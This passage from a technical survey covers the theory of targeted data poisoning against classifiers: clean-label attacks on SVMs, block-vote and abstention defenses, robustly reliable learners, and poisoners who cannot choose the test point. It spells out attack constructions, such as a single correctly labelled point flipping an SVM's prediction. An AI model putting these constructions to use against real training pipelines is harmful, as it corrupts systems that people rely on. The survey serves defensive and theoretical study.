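separates all the examples, poison included, and stays at least 0.33 from each of them. The SVM chooses the separating hyperplane with the largest such distance, so it must also stay at least 0.33 from every example. The test point x₀ is only 0.25 from a negative example and therefore falls on the negative side.

The attack works until the sample contains a positive example that leans towards x₀. To reach an attackable rate of ε, the SVM needs at least exp(n/128)/(768ε) examples, about a quarter of the lower bound for all learners. With 5,000 coordinates, 5,000 training examples and ε just under 1/16, the SVM's expected error on clean data is at most about 5%. But adding one well-chosen example can make it classify almost any positive test point as negative, and positive points make up nearly half of the data.

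The attack can succeed with little effect on overall accuracy. The hyperplane above still labels almost all the other positive points correctly, since they are nearly perpendicular to v. Blum and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks retrained on correctly labelled poison images often misclassified a chosen image, while their overall error hardly changed.

### Must the poison enter the margin?

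Rejecting examples that lie too close to the boundary would not block these attacks. Even if the learner knew the boundary well enough to do this, the exponential bounds would still hold. The single point that defeats the SVM lies 1/16 from the boundary, at the edge of the empty strip, where clean data may also lie. In the reflection attack, the poison lies at least 1.75 times as far from the boundary as the margin requires. The clean and poisoned examples together therefore satisfy the margin condition, and no test based on distance to the boundary would reject them.

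This also shows that the partial-class dimension, which determines the sample size for large-margin learning on clean data, does not determine the sample size needed to protect a chosen test point from correctly labelled poison. With a margin of 1/16, linear classifiers can shatter at most 514 points, whatever the dimension of the data, yet 10¹⁵ examples are not enough for protection in 5,000 dimensions.

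Access to the strip does help the attacker in smaller ways. Consider data on a line with the boundary at 0 and γ = 0.2, so clean points are at least 0.1 from the boundary. An SVM on a line puts its threshold midway between the nearest positive and negative examples. Suppose the test point is at 0.11 and the nearest positive training example is at 0.25. If the attacker must respect the margin, its best negative example is at −0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.075 at most, and the test point is safe. If the attacker can use the strip, a negative example at −0.01 raises the threshold to 0.12, and the SVM mislabels the test point. Access to the strip also forces the covering learner to use the smaller balls, which multiplies their number by at least 2ⁿ over the theoretical minimum.

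### Binary search in the plane

In two dimensions, a better learner needs far fewer examples when the margin is small. A linear classifier in the plane consists of a direction, given by an angle, and an offset. Blum and colleagues search for the direction by repeated halving:

1. The learner starts with all angles from 0 to 2π. If some classifier with angle 0 fits the data, it outputs that classifier.
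2. Otherwise it tries the angle in the middle of the current range. If some offset makes that angle fit all the data, it stops and outputs the result.
3. If not, it keeps the half of the range that contains an angle that fits, and returns to step 2.

The attacker cannot send this search in the wrong direction. If an angle on each side of the midpoint fitted the data, some weighted sum of the two classifiers would point along the midpoint and also fit. So when the midpoint does not fit, every angle that does lies in the same half as the target's, and the sequence of midpoints depends only on the target. Correctly labelled poison can only make the learner go further along that sequence.

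The clean sample limits the damage at each stage. With the angle fixed, the boundaries that fit the data are parallel lines between two extremes. If every consistent classifier has error at most ε′, the lines between those extremes together mislabel at most 2ε′ of the data. Once the range of angles is narrower than about γ/4, the learner's boundary stays inside the empty strip and mislabels no data. The range becomes this narrow after at most log₂(64/γ) stages, so the attackable rate is at most 2ε′ log₂(64/γ). The required sample size is of order log(1/γ)/ε, up to lower-order factors.

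For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 39,000 examples at γ = 0.5 and 99,000 at γ = 0.001. The covering formula for the plane gives about 900 at γ = 0.5 but 730 million at γ = 0.001. The convex chain from the impossibility proof implies that the logarithmic dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable. It makes a learner with m examples fail while keeping a margin of order 7⁻²ᵐ/m, so at a given γ a learner can fail with up to order log(1/γ) examples.

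Binary search can also succeed without an empty strip if narrow strips beside the boundary hold little of the data. If the data are uniform on a disc of radius 1 and the boundary passes through the centre, each strip of width 0.0157 beside the boundary holds at most 1% of the data. The attackable rate is then at most about 22ε′ + 0.02, and about 84,000 examples bring it to 10%. The impossibility theorem still holds because it allows distributions concentrated arbitrarily close to the boundary.

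### Learners that may abstain

Blum and colleagues also asked whether a learner could do better if it were allowed to answer "I don't know" on a small share of inputs. In the tangent-circle attack, the two possible targets agree on both circles except at and immediately around x₀, so the learner would have to abstain only there.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the sequential setting in which most later work has studied abstention. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a fresh draw from the clean distribution or a point the attacker chose, without knowing which. It predicts or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean draws.

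If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can do very well without a margin. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, track the set V of hypotheses that still fit the data through the sum

Σ βᵏ·ρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d,

where ρₖ(V) is the probability that V shatters k fresh clean draws, and β > 0 is a parameter. This sum starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1. The learner computes what would remain of it under each possible label for the new point. If both values are large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger value, so that a mistake reduces the sum by at least a quarter. The number of mistakes is therefore at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), and the expected number of abstentions on clean draws is at most 2T/β. For linear classifiers on ten coordinates,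 d = 11. Over a million rounds with β = T, the learner makes at most 528 mistakes and on average abstains on at most two clean points, however many points the attacker injects.

Learning is harder when the clean distribution is unknown. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for some class of VC dimension 1, mistakes and abstentions on clean points must together reach order √T. They also give the first bound in this setting for linear classifiers in the plane, which is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Yu and Blanchard (2026) prove sublinear bounds in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* for all classes of finite VC dimension if the attacker fixes its injections in advance, and for linear classifiers even if the attacker adapts them to the learner's behaviour.

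Blanchard and colleagues then improved the adaptive bound for linear classifiers on n coordinates. For any α between 0 and 1, their learner makes at most on the order of T^α + n⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and n⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵ T clean abstentions. These bounds are polynomial in n and require no margin, but they are still far from practical. For ten coordinates and α = 1/2, ignoring constants, the bound on abstentions falls below T only after about 10²⁸ rounds.

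These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, which Edelman and Goel still cite as valid, along with the exponential lower bound. The sequential model counts the learner's total errors, and as they explain, an attacker may inject many points to spoil one prediction, which counts as only one mistake. With 1,000 clean examples, for instance, the tangent-circle attack uses 1,000 poison points to make a single test point ambiguous. A low total therefore does not guarantee protection for the one test point the attacker targets. The sequential bounds also do not directly answer the original question of whether abstaining on a small share of inputs can keep the attackable rate low for linear classifiers.

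All these theorems assume that some hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly. Blum and colleagues considered only this case because it is unclear what "correctly labelled" should mean when labels are noisy. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) proposes a definition for random labels and uses it to analyse an abstaining learner for threshold functions on an interval, the simplest class in which the question arises.

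## What changes when the poisoner has a budget or cannot choose the test point?

In the previous section's attacks, the poisoner can add any number of correctly labelled examples and can choose them to spoil one particular test point. If it loses either power, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable again, even without a margin. A margin can still remove the dependence on the input dimension. As before, γ is the distance from the clean data to the boundary, with the data in a ball of radius 1.

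### A vote over blocks

To defend against an attacker who can add at most t examples, Blum and colleagues randomly divide all the data the learner receives into 10t + 1 equal blocks, train one classifier on each, and take a majority vote.

The poison reaches at most t blocks. If the vote misclassifies a test point, at least 5t + 1 classifiers are wrong, and at least 4t + 1 of those were trained on blocks without poison. These blocks are random samples of the clean data because the attacker cannot predict the split. If a classifier trained on such a block has expected error e, the expected attackable rate is at most e(9t + 1)/(4t + 1), which is below 2.25e.

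For a class of VC dimension d, the vote needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and colleagues show that some classes require nearly this many. Their proof repeats the tangent-circle attack on many separate spheres. Only about t/8 training examples fall on each circle, so the attacker has enough budget to build the second circle.

The argument does not depend on what the contaminated blocks contain, so it also holds when the poison is wrongly labelled. Knowing that all the labels are correct therefore does not help in the worst case when the poisoner has a limited budget.

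A learner that must output a single hypothesis from the class can train on a random fraction ε/(3t) of the data. This subsample contains a poisoned point with probability at most about ε/3. The required sample size rises to order dt/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

If the clean data have margin γ, each block can train an SVM, whose expected error after b clean examples is at most about 1/(γ²b) in any dimension. The vote then needs on the order of t/(γ²ε) examples. In the one-point attack from the previous section, the data have 5,000 coordinates and the clean points lie at least 1/16 from the boundary. To bring the attackable rate down to about 1/16 there, a single SVM may need about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples, while a vote of 11 SVMs needs about 90,000.

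### When the poisoner replaces a share of the data

An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data sources can poison more examples as the dataset grows. In the standard model, the adversary sees the sample and the test point and replaces up to a fraction η of the examples with anything it likes. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed that learning remains possible if η shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found the best achievable error for constant η. If some hypothesis in the class fits the clean data perfectly, this error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches a constant.

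Their learner also votes over blocks. It splits m examples into about 7ηm blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each, so the adversary can poison at most a seventh of the blocks. When the vote is wrong, at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the blocks are unpoisoned but still produce classifiers that misclassify the test point. With a good base learner, a classifier trained on 1/(7η) examples has an expected error of about 7dη, so the attack succeeds on at most a fraction of about 20dη of the test points. More data does not lower this bound, because the amount of poison grows in proportion.

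The factor d is unavoidable. Suppose the class shatters d points, and all but one of them have probability just below η. If the test point is one of these low-probability points, the adversary can replace every copy of it in a large sample, and the learner can only guess its label. These points have a total probability of about (d − 1)η, so the error is at least about half of that. Against untargeted malicious noise, a learner with unlimited time can keep its error close to η for any d. A targeted adversary does more damage because it can use its whole budget against whichever test point is drawn.

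With a margin of γ, 1/γ² replaces d in both the upper and lower bounds. A vote of SVMs limits the error to about 20η/γ². Linear classifiers can shatter 1/γ² perpendicular points with margin γ if there are enough coordinates, so the example above then forces an error of about η/(2γ²). For γ = 0.1, the best achievable error is between about 50η and 2,000η. The SVM vote guarantees an error of at most 10% if the adversary replaces no more than 1 example in 20,000, and no learner can guarantee this once the share is much above 1 in 500.

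This vote is efficient, but it tolerates a corrupted share of only order εγ², which is no better than training on a sample small enough to contain no corrupted examples. The efficient learners tolerate a share of order εγ when the noise is untargeted.

The vote is an improper learner, but Hanneke and colleagues also give a proper learner for linear classifiers on n coordinates, with an error of order n³η.

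### Noisy labels and random predictions

In the agnostic setting, where no hypothesis has to fit the clean data perfectly, a deterministic learner can fail badly. In the simplest case, the learner sees many tosses of a coin and must predict one more. The adversary already knows the outcome of that toss and can change a fraction η of the others.

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts the majority of 10,000 tosses. The number of heads is rarely more than 150 away from 5,000, so an adversary who can change 150 tosses (1.5%) can nearly always make the majority disagree with the test toss. This raises the error from 50% to nearly 100%.

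Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. As the coin's bias changes from all tails to all heads, the learner's prediction must switch at some bias, and there a few changes to the sample are usually enough to flip it. The error is then at least about twice the best achievable without poison. They also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times that optimum, plus a term of order dη.

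A learner that makes random choices avoids most of this damage. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* analyses a learner that predicts the majority of a small random subsample of about 1/η tosses, which is 67 tosses for η = 1.5%. On average the adversary has changed only one of them, while the number of heads typically varies by about four by chance. The error rises from 50% to about 60%.

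For a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The learner achieves this by picking a hypothesis at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the hypothesis's error on the sample, so changing a few examples shifts the probabilities only slightly. The proved upper bound, 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), is below 1 only when dη is less than about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

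The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can draw a number r between 0 and 1, compute the probability that the subsampling method predicts heads, and predict heads if that probability is at least r. In the coin example, the adversary can lower the probability from about 50% to 40%, so it changes the prediction only when r falls between 0.4 and 0.5. For any given r, the learner is deterministic, and there is some coin bias at which the adversary can change its prediction. But the adversary has to fix the bias before the learner draws r, so it can't choose the bias to match r.

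### How much poison one answer withstands

A block vote also shows how much poison each prediction can withstand. If 500 blocks vote positive and 200 vote negative, the adversary must alter at least 150 blocks to produce a tie, so the prediction withstands 149 replacements. This certificate guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same, not that it is correct. A learner that labels everything negative could guarantee the same stability against any amount of poison.

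*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee. For each test point, a robustly reliable learner returns a label and a level η. The label must be correct whenever the target is in the class and the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η of the sample.

To find the level, the learner compares the best hypothesis that labels x positive with the best one that labels x negative. Suppose that, on 1,000 examples, the first makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 60. The learner answers "positive" with a level of 5.9%. If the adversary corrupted at most 59 examples, the target disagrees with at most 59 of the 1,000, so it cannot label x negative.

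No learner can give stronger guarantees of this kind. Suppose some hypothesis labels x differently from the target and disagrees with it on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. The adversary can relabel half of the examples where they disagree, so that the data fit both hypotheses equally well. A point can therefore keep its guarantee at level η under every attack only if all hypotheses this close to the target agree on its label. Balcan and colleagues calculate that, for linear classifiers on data spread uniformly over a ball in nine dimensions, a large enough sample with 1% poison still guarantees labels for more than 80% of points.

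Distance from the boundary matters when the learner has to be efficient. Balcan and colleagues consider malicious noise and log-concave data with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. An existing algorithm finds a linear classifier with error of order η, which for such data means that its direction differs from the target's by an angle of order η. Rotating a hyperplane by a small angle θ changes a point's distance from it by at most θ times the point's length, which is typically about √n. A point's label is therefore guaranteed if the point lies farther than η√n from the learned boundary, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

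With 100 coordinates and η = 0.1%, this distance is about 0.01, and the method gives no guarantee for the roughly 1% of the data that lie closer. In effect, it requires a margin only at the test point, not for the whole distribution.

Without such assumptions on the data, computing the guarantee is hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who can only change labels. They study the fewest changes needed for some linear classifier to fit all the data and give the test point the label the adversary wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

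The proof turns a graph into a dataset, with a negative example for each node and a positive example for each edge. Once the test point is negative, an edge's example can stay positive only if the label of one of its two nodes changes. The problem is then to find the fewest nodes that touch every edge, which is a classic NP-complete problem. As published, the reduction works only for hyperplanes through the origin, because a classifier with a free offset can satisfy all the labels without any changes. Adding enough positive examples at the origin makes the reduction work for hyperplanes with an offset too.

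A lower bound on the number of changes is still a valid guarantee. Gupta and colleagues obtain one by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. They also search for small sets of changes that succeed. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found that changing only two labels could make a linear classifier classify a 0 as a 4.

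For very flexible classes, even a learner with unlimited time may not be able to guarantee anything, because some hypothesis may fit all the data and still mislabel x. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) addresses this with a measure of the target's complexity. Given a limit b on the number of corrupted examples, the learner returns a label and a range of complexities, and the label is correct if the target's complexity falls in that range.

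The separation between the classes could serve as such a measure, where a narrower gap counts as more complex. Suppose four positive training examples lie within 0.05 of x, and the adversary has corrupted at most three examples. Then at least one of the four is genuine, so x must be positive if the classes are more than 0.05 apart. The learner can guarantee this label for every target with a gap wider than 0.05, even if the hypothesis class contains all functions.

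### A test point drawn at random

In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study a poisoner who cannot choose the test point. The poisoner sees m clean examples and can add any number of correctly labelled ones, but the test point is a fresh random draw. The same additions must therefore work against all test points at once, whereas the attacks in the previous section used different poison for each point.

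Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs any hypothesis in the class that fits the data, still works against this adversary. A hypothesis that fits the whole dataset also fits the m clean examples, which are still a random sample. Its expected error is therefore at most of order d log(m/d)/m, the same bound as without the added examples.

Some algorithms that do better than ERM on clean data depend more heavily on the randomness of the sample. The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves an expected error of at most d/(m + 1) on clean data, and it is also the general-purpose learner for partial concept classes. To label a point x, it works as follows:

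1. It lists every labelling that the class can give to the training inputs and x together.
2. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one input.
3. It gives each link a direction, keeping the largest number of links that leave any one labelling as small as possible.
4. If the training labels leave both labels possible for x, it follows the direction of the link between the two remaining labellings.

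On clean data, each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the test point. The number of links leaving the correct labelling equals the number of inputs the algorithm would get wrong if they were the test point. For a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm can keep this number to at most d.

Adding correctly labeled examples can make this algorithm fail even when d = 1. Suppose there are 2,000 inputs, each with a twin that never occurs in clean data. Each hypothesis labels one input and its twin positive and everything else negative. The target labels everything negative. The learner gets 1,000 clean examples.

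Without poison, the all-negative labelling has a link for each distinct training input and one for an unseen test input. At most one of these links can point away from it, so the algorithm is rarely wrong. The adversary adds the twin of every training input, correctly labelled negative. A hypothesis that labels a training input positive now differs from the target on two inputs in the graph, so its link disappears. Only the link for the test input remains, and both of its directions are equally good by the algorithm's criterion. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, it mislabels an unseen input half the time. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the expected error is at least 1/4.

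The failure depends on the adversary seeing the clean sample first. If the adversary must fix its additions in advance, the algorithm keeps its bound of d/(m + 1). Bagging and similar majority votes are less fragile. A constant number of additions raises their error to order d log(m/d)/m for some classes, which is no worse than the ERM bound. It is an open question whether any learner can achieve order d/m against this adversary.

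### Do large-margin linear classifiers escape?

Partial concept classes have no general alternative when the one-inclusion graph algorithm fails, because the proof for ERM relies on uniform convergence, which partial classes can lack. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether every learnable partial class has a learner whose error tends to zero under such additions. Linear classifiers with a margin form a partial class, so they could in principle lose their dimension-free learnability.

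If the additions also keep the margin, however, the usual margin bounds still apply to these classifiers. The target has margin γ on both the clean and added examples, so an SVM finds a classifier with at least that margin on all of them. Larsen and Schalburg's 2025 bound covers every linear classifier with margin γ on a random sample, regardless of how the learner chose it. Because the clean examples are such a sample, the SVM keeps its clean-data bound of order ln(eγ²m)/(γ²m), plus a confidence term, for any number of coordinates or additions.

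The expected-error bound of order 1/(γ²m), which has no logarithmic factor, does not carry over in the same way, because its proof relies on the test point being interchangeable with the training examples and the added examples break that symmetry.

This is consistent with the previous section's one-point attack on an SVM, which also respected the margin, because no fixed set of additions can make the SVM misclassify most of the possible targets at once.

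The argument is weaker if the adversary can place correctly labelled examples inside the empty strip, where the partial class leaves labels undefined. The target may then have only a tiny margin on the received data. A learner with enough computing time could choose the classifier that leaves the fewest examples short of margin γ. If the adversary adds k examples, at most k clean ones fall short of that margin, and the same theorem gives an error of about k/m plus smaller terms. For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 additions to a million clean examples, that is a little over 1%, ignoring constants. Once k is comparable to m, this bound is vacuous, leaving only the ERM bound for all linear classifiers on n coordinates, which is of order n log(m/n)/m and so depends on the dimension again.
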